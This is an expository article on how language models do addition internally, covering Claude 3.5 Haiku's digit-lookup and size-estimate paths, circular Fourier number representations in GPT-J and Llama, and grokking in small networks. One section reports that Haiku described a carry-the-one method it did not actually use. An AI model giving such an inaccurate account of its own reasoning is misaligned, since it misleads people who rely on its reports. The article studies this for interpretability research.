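| Both numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
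| Sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The researchers read the approximate values off the operand plots, so 57 and 60 can both stand for 59. Describing two paths is a simplification, since Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third, of intermediate precision, which also helps determine the size of the sum. In the last layers, the paths converge on features for sums ending in 95 and then on the answer, 95.

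The researchers call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, because each one links a property of the two inputs to a property of the output. The network needs this intermediate stage for a mathematical reason. A feature that receives separate information about two numbers a and b has a total input of the form g(a) + h(b), with any threshold included in g. Suppose it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so that both inputs are positive. Then

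[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)] > 0

and at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No single feature can recognise "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. But one set of features can recognise particular pairs, and a later feature can collect all the pairs with the same result. Ameisen and colleagues found this arrangement in the weights between features: those for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8 both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5.

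This fills a gap in the neuron-level account, which identified neurons for answers with a certain last digit but didn't explain how the model computes that digit. Haiku appears to have memorised the last digit of the sum for each pair of digits, such as 5 when the sum is 15, much as children memorise addition tables.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. Reversing the input features for a final 6 or a final 9 suppressed the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Reversing the approximate-size features of the two numbers did the opposite. Reversing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, which is consistent with the model keeping an approximate sum but losing the information needed to select the exact one.

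### When an estimate and a last digit are enough

Combining an approximate size with an exact last digit can give an exact answer. Let S be the correct sum and E the estimate. Every number with the same last digit as S has the form S + 10k, where k is a whole number. If the estimate is off by less than 5, then for any k other than 0

|E − (S + 10k)| ≥ 10|k| − |E − S| > 5

so S is the only candidate within 5 of the estimate. For 36 + 59, the estimate is 92 and the nearest numbers ending in 5 are 85, 95 and 105, at distances of 7, 3 and 13. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to 95. An estimate of 90 would leave a tie between 85 and 95, and one of 89 would lead to 85, an error of exactly ten.

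The network adds the two paths' scores for each number rather than picking the candidate nearest the estimate. The number 95 scores higher than 85 and 105, which have the same last digit, if the size path contributes more to 95 than to either of them. It scores higher than 92 if the last-digit path's bonus for ending in 5 is larger than whatever 92 gains by being closer to the estimate. If the size path's contribution falls off evenly on both sides of the estimate, the first condition holds exactly when the estimate is off by less than 5. The spread of about five numbers after the lookup features were reversed suggests that the size path is precise enough. Haiku's correct answers on all 10,000 sums also suggest this, but a direct check would measure the estimate's error on each sum.

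The digit table needs at most 100 entries, while a full table of these sums needs 10,000. The size path could also use a table. If it sorted each number into one of 20 bands of five and used the band's middle value, each number would be off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4, which is just accurate enough. This would add 400 entries, for a total of 500. For numbers up to 999, the digit table would stay the same, but the size table would need 40,000 entries to keep the estimate within 5. Haiku's bands are less tidy than these, however, and the size path may not need a table at all, since a network can detect ranges more easily than last digits.

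### Where the carry goes

In Haiku's graph, the features for 6 + 9 lead to "ends in 5", and no feature represents carrying the 1. The extra ten comes from the size path, which uses the sizes of 36 and 59 and so already includes the 6 and the 9.

The best evidence for this is that the features for sums near 92 mostly survived when the researchers suppressed the last-digit path. If those features had depended on a carry from the units, they should have weakened too. The altered answers are less informative. With the 6 suppressed, the model gave 98, as though it had added 9 to itself, but a column adder would also give 98 for 39 + 59, because 9 + 9 produces a carry too. With the 9 suppressed, the model gave 91, whereas the same pattern would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

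A sharper test would replace the lookup feature for 6 + 9 with one for a pair that doesn't carry, such as 1 + 2. The model should then answer 83 if it carries from the units, but 93 if it combines an estimate near 92 with a final digit of 3.

### The same feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at where the 6 + 9 feature was active in ordinary text. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements that listed start and end times but had no plus sign. The earlier measurements lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one began at minute 6, so the model predicted it would end at minute 45. The feature was also active in a table of a company's rising costs.

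Its most surprising use was in academic citations. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, here 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features also seen in plain sums, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the 6 + 9 feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

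The swap is good evidence that the feature does the same job in a citation as in a sum, since it changed the last digit of the year to the one the table predicts and left the other digits unchanged. But it tests only the second half of the path, from the digit pair to the answer. The evidence for the first half, in which the model obtains a 9 from what it has learned about the journal, comes from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a citation requires addition.

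Haiku can also use a sum as a step towards another answer. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) \* 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model to output 9 by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate features that use the 9 as an input rather than as the answer. Lindsey and colleagues say this graph suggests a general strategy for reusing the same lookup features in different calculations.

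This reuse matters for the wider question because a collection of memorised sums would not obviously help with a journal's publication date. The entry for 6 + 9 is more like a shared part that the model can use wherever it has two quantities to add. Naganna and colleagues also found reuse across contexts in Llama's neurons, but the digit table adds reuse across numbers, since the same entry serves 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and every other sum of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

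The features also build on one another, which the neuron-removal experiments could not establish. Ameisen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the "bag of heuristics" with a "graph of heuristics". They still call the individual features heuristics, and they found that almost none of them represented the complete answer before the last few layers. Whether this graph counts as an algorithm depends partly on how one defines the word.

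### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They also traced the answer to this version of the question and found the same kinds of features as before, for both the estimate and the digit lookup.

The explanation correctly describes how people add, and the model probably learned it from people's descriptions. Training taught the model to predict both explanations of arithmetic and the results of arithmetic, but didn't require the two abilities to share a mechanism. The model also produced the explanation in later forward passes, after "95" was already in the text. So a fluent account of a method is poor evidence that the model used it.

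The mismatch is equally poor evidence for any other mechanism. No one could tell from the conversation alone whether Haiku carries digits, estimates, or looks up every sum in a table. The evidence for the two paths comes from the graph and the interventions, and it would be just as strong if the model had never offered an explanation.

A model can also describe its calculations correctly. In another example from the same paper, Haiku had to work out the square root of 0.64 as part of a longer problem, and its written steps matched the graph. Haiku wrote these steps before its final answer, so it could use them to reach that answer.

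### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they call the examples "undoubtedly a biased sample". This selection probably affects addition less than most of their other cases, because the operand plots and the weights between features cover all 10,000 sums and show a similar structure. Still, the detailed interventions concern one sum and one citation.

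The corrections added to the copy are a more serious problem for claims about what is absent. They enter the graph as error nodes, which influence other features but have no inputs and no interpretation, so they could in principle contain a feature for the carry. The experiment in which the size path survived makes this less likely but can't rule it out, because the researchers reported only that the path stayed mostly intact.

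The method takes attention weights as given, which causes less trouble for addition than for other tasks. Ameisen and colleagues show that on a multiple-choice question, the method misses the important step entirely, because the model finds the right option through attention. When the model adds two numbers, attention seems mainly to bring them to the "=" sign, as it does in Llama, and the features at that position do the rest of the computation. The graphs do not show why attention moves those numbers there, which is one reason the explanation of the citation example remains incomplete.

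The interventions also have weaknesses as tests. Holding attention fixed and reversing one feature almost guarantees that the features it feeds directly will respond as the graph predicts. Only the indirect effects, especially the change in the answer, really test the graph. The researchers often had to push features to negative values to change an answer, although setting them to zero should have been enough if the graph were complete. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first, but predictions were much less accurate for features many layers later.

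Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because its weights are not public. In May 2025, Anthropic released its software for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from several organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, later published joint replications and extensions of the method on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs it produces.

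The most relevant follow-up on arithmetic, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), traced the same 10,000 sums through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a transcoder. It found neurons for the sum's last digit, its tens digit, and other remainders, such as whether the sum is even or odd. These features are therefore not just a product of the transcoder, though the model tested is no newer than Haiku.

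### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

An estimate accurate to within 5 is harder to make for three-digit sums, and a model might do better by treating each digit separately. *Modular Arithmetic* tested this in OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and two Llama 3 models, and found separate groups of neurons for each digit position. To find the groups, the researchers looked for neurons whose activation varied with the pair of digits in one place. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units. A neuron that responds similarly to all three, and differently to problems with other units digits, is a candidate for the units group.

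The groups were largely distinct, but they were also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60 per cent of the MLP neurons in an average layer belonged to a group, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that 1.5 per cent were enough for arithmetic. Membership in a group therefore shows that a neuron is sensitive to a digit, but the model may not need that neuron for arithmetic.

The researchers then copied one group's activations from one addition problem into another, using 200 pairs of problems without carries. The table gives the percentage of cases in which only the intended digit of the model's answer changed.

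| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

These results use the best of several cut-offs for group membership, so they are somewhat inflated. Even so, changing exactly one digit of a three-digit answer in half the cases would be hard to explain if the model stored each sum whole. The separation is imperfect. In Llama 3 8B, copying the units group added 31 percentage points to the probability of the answer with only the units digit changed, but it also added 11 points to the probability of the answer with both the units and tens digits changed. The much lower rates in the 70-billion-parameter model could mean that its groups are less separate, or that other neurons contribute more to the same computation.

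When the researchers plotted the highest-scoring neurons, they found one in the hundreds group that responds to answers from 900 to 999, that is, to a 9 in the hundreds place. Another, in the units group, responds to even answers. Some of the range and remainder rules that Nikankin and colleagues listed may therefore be parts of a digit-by-digit process, although the researchers describe this comparison as small and preliminary.

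Gemma 2's tokenizer instead splits numbers into single digits, so the model needs to produce only the hundreds digit in the first forward pass. In that pass, it has a large hundreds group, a tens group confined to a few layers, and no units group. The researchers suggest that the tens group may detect whether a carry will affect the hundreds digit. The tokenizer seems to determine which digits a model computes together, while computation by digit position appears with either kind of tokenizer.

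The researchers tested whether the groups pass carries to one another by copying the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries, into 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry. The answer should become 582 if the units group also controls the carry, and 572 if it controls only the last digit. Across 200 such pairs in Llama 3 8B, answers without the carry gained the most probability, and copying the tens group gave the same pattern. The researchers conclude that the model probably handles carries by a separate mechanism, which they did not locate.

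As in Haiku's graph, the last-digit path does not produce the carry here, but the result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that an overall estimate does. The estimate for 347 + 231 should be close to 578, and the nearest number to 578 that ends in 2 is 582, not 572. In other pairs the answer without the carry is closer, so the average over all 200 pairs doesn't distinguish an estimate of the whole sum from separate control of each digit. Sorting the pairs by which answer is closer to the original sum would be a simple way to test this.

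## Numbers as circles: evidence for a shared addition mechanism

The last digit of a sum or difference wraps round, so 7 + 5 ends in 2. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to find this digit with a memorised table of digit pairs. A model that represents numbers as positions on a circle could find it without a table. Several studies report such circles, and one describes a shared addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model in which Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics.

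### Adding by turning a circle

Suppose the ten digits are placed 36° apart around a circle, with 0 at 0°. Then 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, and 144° is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Subtracting 288° from 216° gives −72°, which is the same position as 288°, so 6 − 8 gives 8 modulo 10.

On this circle, 6, 16 and 226 share a position, because the circle encodes only the remainder on division by 10. A Fourier feature with period T represents a number n by two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). Several circles together can identify a number. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an article by Goodfire, the AI company behind the Llama 3.1 study, gives the example of 17, which is at 1 on a circle of period 2, at 2 on one of period 5, at 7 on one of period 10 and at 17 on one of period 100. The period-100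 circle alone separates all the numbers from 0 to 99, but consecutive numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 17 into 16 or 18. Consecutive numbers are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle, so noise is less likely to confuse them there.

A network stores coordinates, not angles, so it needs a way to get the coordinates of a sum from those of the two numbers. If the numbers are at angles x and y, two identities from trigonometry provide it:

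cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 6 and 8, the first gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, which is the cosine of 144°.

Both identities require multiplication. The residual stream can only add the two position vectors, and their sum points halfway between them, at 252°. But an MLP neuron in a Llama model multiplies two readings of the residual stream, which could be a coordinate of the first number and a coordinate of the second. Older models such as GPT-J have no built-in multiplication, but several of their neurons can approximate it together.

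A single product is not enough, because

cos x cos y = ½ cos(x + y) + ½ cos(x − y)

and the second term depends on the difference between the numbers. Subtracting sin x sin y removes that term. A model that uses the identity therefore needs several neurons for each period, and any one of them, examined alone, would look like an imperfect rule about the two numbers.

### From waves in the scores to the Clock method

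GPT-2 XL can hardly add as released, but after further training on sums of numbers up to 260 it answered 99.7 per cent of unseen problems correctly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, applied the logit lens to this retrained model. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, its top prediction was rarely right but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers refined it. On 15 + 93 = 108, for example, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 favoured numbers ending in 8.

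Zhou and colleagues broke each layer's scores down into waves and found that the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves raised the scores of numbers of roughly the right size, and short waves raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder. The five largest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108 as the answer to 15 + 93. Removing the long waves from the attention outputs, or the short ones from the MLP outputs, did not hurt performance, so in this model the MLPs mainly estimated the size and attention mainly handled the remainders. The same network trained on addition from random starting weights used only long waves and was less accurate. But a model with random starting weights reached perfect test accuracy when given token vectors from a model already trained on ordinary text.

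In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Given a short instruction, the models solved 80.5, 77.2 and 98 per cent of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers modelled the internal vector for a number a as

h(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

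where C is a matrix fitted to the data. The list has nine entries: the number itself and two coordinates for each of the four circles. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix approximation of the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. An approximation that kept the nine directions in which the vectors varied most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial of the same size raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the helix's result is not merely due to the formula's flexibility.

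Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the "Clock" method, named in earlier work on small networks that learned modular addition. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices of both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores. About 1 per cent of the neurons were enough for the model to solve 80 per cent of the problems. When the researchers replaced the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept roughly three-quarters of that performance.

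They suspect that the middle MLPs use the cosine identity to turn two helices into one, but could not isolate it in the network. The helix of the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama probably uses a modified method. The helix did worse than the nine-direction approximation on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it misses some of what GPT-J's number vectors contain.

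A preliminary test suggests that a model would use circles because adding along a straight line is too inaccurate. A line fits GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer in fewer than 20 per cent of the problems with answers below 100. GPT-J itself solved over 80 per cent of them.

Circles should also produce characteristic mistakes. If each circle adds cos(2πd/T) to the score of a candidate at distance d from the correct answer, the scores for 6 + 8 are as follows, assuming that all four circles count equally:

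| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by ten scores only slightly below the correct one, and most of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by ten, with 46 per cent ten too low and 28 per cent ten too high. The low answers were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry, which is evidence against the model adding column by column and dropping carries. Combining an estimate with a last digit, as Haiku does, would produce the same errors, so they do not favour circles over that account. Because these circles give 14 and 114 the same score, a model also needs something else to tell them apart, such as the straight part of the helix. Many neurons in GPT-J's late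 layers also had an effect with a period of 200, which could separate numbers below 100 from those above.

### Periodic patterns without usable remainders

Researchers looking for circles usually start with peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a model's number vectors. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these peaks in every kind of language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in text. A peak alone is therefore not evidence that a model calculates with remainders.

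To show the difference, Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. The probe got remainders on division by 10 right about 87 per cent of the time in a transformer, the architecture of the models discussed so far. It did no better than guessing in an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM had a larger peak at period 10. A peak means only that the average vectors differ between groups, such as numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. If the vectors within each group vary much more than the averages, and in the same directions, the groups overlap and a probe can't separate them. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for reading remainders this way.

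They also changed the training text to see where usable remainders come from. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers in one passage for those in another, its accuracy for division by 10 fell from 87 to about 36 per cent. The contexts in which numbers occur therefore affect how well the probe can read remainders, even when the text isn't about arithmetic. In every condition, the probe could barely read remainders on division by 3, 7 or 9.

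Networks trained only on addition learned usable remainders when the numbers spanned several tokens, because each output token is then a sum that wraps round at 1,000. When every number was a single token, the result varied with the training method and the random starting weights. The periods also depended on the number system. Training in base 15 produced remainders on division by 3, 5 and 15. So learning to add does not inevitably produce circles of periods 2, 5 and 10.

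Four of the five researchers also wrote the GPT-2 XL paper, and they now say that inferring modular structure from peaks alone is unreliable. The objection doesn't apply to the patching results in GPT-J, where changing the helix changed the answer. Fu and colleagues also report that probes recover remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 nearly perfectly in models with up to 671 billion parameters. Usable remainders are therefore common in models much larger than GPT-J, though the probes don't show how those models add.

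### How Llama gets from August to February

Llama 3.1 8B represents months, weekdays and hours as circles of their own, which makes them a good test of what a model does with its circles. Feucht and colleagues found that, to answer "What month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then maps 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle of months.

The model's accuracy already suggests this. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when the sum was larger and the answer wrapped round to the start of the year. Wrapping should not lower accuracy if the model adds on a circle of months, where December to January is a step like any other.

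To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information. Suppose the matrix R contains the directions for the starting month. The researchers run the model on two questions, take the vector h₁ from one and h₂ from the other, and replace h₁ with

h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁)

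This changes only the part of h₁ that lies along those directions. If h₁ comes from "two months after April" and h₂ from "six months after October", the model should answer December, which is two months after October. An optimiser adjusts R so that these swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible, and the researchers then test R on new pairs.

Before the MLP in layer 18, eight directions were enough to swap the starting month with 93 per cent success, and another eight swapped the number of months to add with 98 per cent success. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer through its own directions began to work. The same change happened in layer 18 for weekdays, hours and plain addition. The two numbers in a plain sum were harder to separate, and swapping them succeeded 62 and 64 per cent of the time. At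 the position where the model answers, the circle of months did not appear until layers 22 to 25.

Patching between tasks showed that the result in layer 18 is a number. When the researchers copied the relevant directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such patches succeeded at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. Patching from "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but patching from them produced different numbers.

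The patches also showed that the model sometimes computed the right sum but still gave the wrong answer. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but a patch into a plain addition problem can reveal that it had computed 30. For questions it answered incorrectly, 63 per cent of the patches produced the right sum. In those cases, the error came later, when the model converted the sum into a month.

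Patches into sums had an odd side effect, a "+100 echo": the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and sometimes exceeded it. Feucht and colleagues suggest this happens because the model never needs a hundreds digit for months, whose sums are always small. The circles they found could also account for the echo. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

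### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues found 28 MLP neurons in layer 18, or 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, whose output vectors lay largely within the directions for the sum. Setting these 28 to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86 per cent. On problems about months, where the number added was at most twelve, accuracy was 81 per cent with the layer intact, 37 per cent without the 28 neurons and 78 per cent with only those neurons active in the layer.

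The neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 group has a similar activation for sums of 4, 14 and 24, and its output vector lies in the plane of the period-10 circle. Each group's outputs add up to a vector that points to the answer's position on that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 and period-10 groups both point to 2, the correct remainder when the answer, 22, is divided by 5 or 10. Goodfire describes this as solving several smaller addition problems in parallel.

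Two of the neurons handle parity. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Removing only these two moved probability from the correct answer to the numbers immediately above and below it, as one would expect after losing a circle on which consecutive numbers are furthest apart.

Some neurons approximate the multiplication that the cosine identity requires. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one of their two readings mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In one neuron of the period-5 group, one reading is high when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is high when the number to add leaves remainder 1 on division by 5. In plain addition, though, both readings depend on both numbers. The identity is still a plausible explanation of plain addition, and it is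 better supported than in GPT-J, but nobody has yet derived it from the weights.

The strongest causal claim, that the circles control the answer, needs qualifying. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain sums, then used them to set the sum to a chosen value in the other tasks. The average answer moved as predicted, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, and the method still largely failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. Weekdays also behaved as though Monday were 5 in the patching experiments, which the researchers can't fully explain.

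The set of 28 neurons may also be too small. When only these neurons were active in layer 18, most of the new errors involved large numbers. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye, so it may have excluded neurons with long periods. That test left the rest of the network intact, including every later MLP. The results come from one 2024 model and don't cover how it turns 14 into February.

That last step may explain a puzzling result from a follow-up study. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on harder month questions, with sums up to 96, and it got 36.3 per cent right. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the layer-18 representations of the starting month and the number of months closer to perfect circles. Accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, even though the training did not reward correct answers. Ordinary training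 on the correct months gave 71.9 per cent.

But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles back into the original model, accuracy barely changed, at 37.3 per cent. They recovered most of the gain when they copied the 16 directions that training had changed most. The training must therefore have improved something besides the circles. If the original model often had the right sum already but failed to convert it into a month, tidier inputs would not help, but changing the conversion would. The success of the training supports the idea that the circles are closely connected to the model's calculation, but the copying results show that the calculation also depends on something else.

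### Rules or parts of a circle

A neuron in Llama's period-10 group favours answers with a certain last digit, so on its own it looks like one of the remainder rules in the bag of heuristics. Those rules may therefore be parts of a single Fourier mechanism that Nikankin and colleagues studied one neuron at a time. The same could be true of some of the other types of heuristic they describe. A rule for answers with a 6 in the tens place repeats every 100 numbers, and a wave with a period of 100 looks like a range rule if the answers span less than 100.

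Other rules fit less well. Nikankin and colleagues describe their neuron for answers from 150 to 180 as active only in that range. A wave with a period of 100 would also peak between 50 and 80, and their plots covered enough numbers to show that second peak. They also labelled one neuron as a rule for answers divisible by 8, and 8 is not among the six periods. They had already replied to the GPT-2 XL study that Fourier features are "only a part of a more complex mechanism". Kantamneni and Tegmark partly agree, noting that some of the Llama 3 neurons look unlike anything they found in GPT-J.

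The two Llama studies also differ in what they examined:

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Range of answers | 0 to 1,000 | Up to 200 |
| Tasks | Addition, subtraction, multiplication, division | Addition, months, weekdays, hours |
| MLPs analysed | The last 16 layers | Layer 18 |
| Neurons | 3,200 for each operation | 28 |
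| Neurons chosen by | Effect on the answer when patched | Overlap of their output with the directions for the sum |

The range of operations matters because circles suit addition and subtraction much better than multiplication. Adding two angles gives the angle of the sum, but no equally simple step gives the angle of the product. A model could therefore add with circles and still multiply with a looser collection of rules.

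The difference in layers suggests a way to combine the two accounts. Layer 18 might compute the sum on several circles, and neurons in later layers might use those circles to raise the scores of particular answers. GPT-J has a similar division at layer 19, and in the Llama 3 examples the rules about answers were more common in the last layers. If so, many of the heuristics are real but all depend on the same sum.

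An experiment on Llama 3 8B could test this. After the layer that computes the sum, a researcher would rotate the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 by the equivalent of adding 1, without changing their size, and record the activity of all the heuristic neurons in later layers. If these neurons use a shared sum, a neuron for answers ending in 4 should respond to problems whose answers end in 3, and every other last-digit neuron should shift by the same step. Neurons that compute their rules directly from the two original numbers should not change. Rotating the longer-period circles would likewise test the range rules. Repeating the experiment with multiplication would show whether the shared mechanism extends beyond sums and differences.

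## Small networks trained on one task

The "Clock" method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J comes from research on much smaller networks that do only modular addition. With a modulus of 113, such a network has 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can run all of them, inspect every weight and compare the whole mechanism with an exact formula. They can also save copies of the network during training to see when a mechanism forms, and retrain it many times under different conditions.

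Unlike a language model, a single-task network can use all its capacity for one task, and it may train on a large share of all possible problems thousands of times. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) caution in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that larger models use bigger and more numerous circuits on much harder tasks. Studying a small network can therefore prove that training can produce a certain kind of mechanism, and help identify the conditions, but it can't show that Llama or Claude contains the same mechanism.

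### From memorising to a general method

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

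The finished network represents each number as a position on five circles and uses trigonometric identities to find the position of the sum. Consecutive numbers are k/113 of a turn apart, where k is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 depending on the circle. To score a candidate answer c for a + b, the network adds up

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five values of k. For the correct answer, every cosine is 1, so the total is 5 if the circles count equally. For a candidate that is off by one, the total is about −2, because only one of the five cosines is positive.

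The evidence for this mechanism is more complete than any available for a language model. The matrix that turns neuron activations into scores can be approximated using ten directions, two for each circle, with an error of under 0.55 per cent. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using waves of a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made performance much worse, while keeping only those five cut the loss by 70 per cent, which suggests that the rest is mostly noise. In GPT-J, by comparison, fitted waves preserved about three-quarters of the performance.

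Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to find when the mechanism formed. For each copy of the network saved during training, they removed these frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. The loss should barely rise if the network had only memorised the pairs, but rise sharply if it relied on the circles. They also did the reverse, keeping only the five frequencies.

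Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the frequencies harmed its performance more and more, although its results with them left in stayed flat on both sets of pairs. Test accuracy then jumped while the network was losing its memorised answers. The general method therefore developed gradually and was largely in place before the network's results changed.

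For thousands of passes, the network contained both memorised sums and a general method, and its correct answers on familiar problems didn't show which one produced them. The same could be true of a language model, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other.

### Unreliable neurons and an exact sum

In a small network trained on modular addition, each neuron alone predicts the answer poorly, and the network is accurate only because the neurons' errors cancel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in a network without attention. In its main example, 512 neurons add modulo 23. After training, each neuron responds to waves of one frequency w, shifted by an angle φ that differs between neurons. The neuron's effect on the output scores follows a wave shifted by 2φ.

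For their theory, He and colleagues use neurons that square their input. Apart from a scaling factor, such a neuron contributes this to the score of candidate c:

[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)]² × cos(wc + 2φ)

Standard identities turn this into

2cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(wc + 2φ) + ½cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ) + ½cos(w(a + b − c))]

Only the last term in the square brackets is useful, because it is largest when c is the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on φ. Neurons with the same frequency have shifts spread almost evenly around the circle, so these errors cancel when the network adds the neurons' contributions. The useful term doesn't depend on φ, so it doesn't cancel. He and colleagues call this majority voting.

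This result weakens the inference that Llama 3 uses a bag of heuristics because its individual neurons look like heuristics. In the small network, each neuron looks like an unreliable rule that favours a scattered set of answers, and the network adds many such neurons together in no particular order. That nearly fits the definition of a bag of heuristics, yet the neurons together follow one short formula because their shifts are evenly spaced. A researcher who labelled each neuron separately would miss this relation. Nikankin and colleagues' matching test compares neurons with rules one at a time, so it could not have detected such a relation in Llama 3.

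### The Clock and the Pizza

The factor 2cos²(w(a − b)/2) in the formula doesn't cancel, so the useful signal is weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness in some networks trained to add modulo 59, and took it as a sign that these networks use a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues described.

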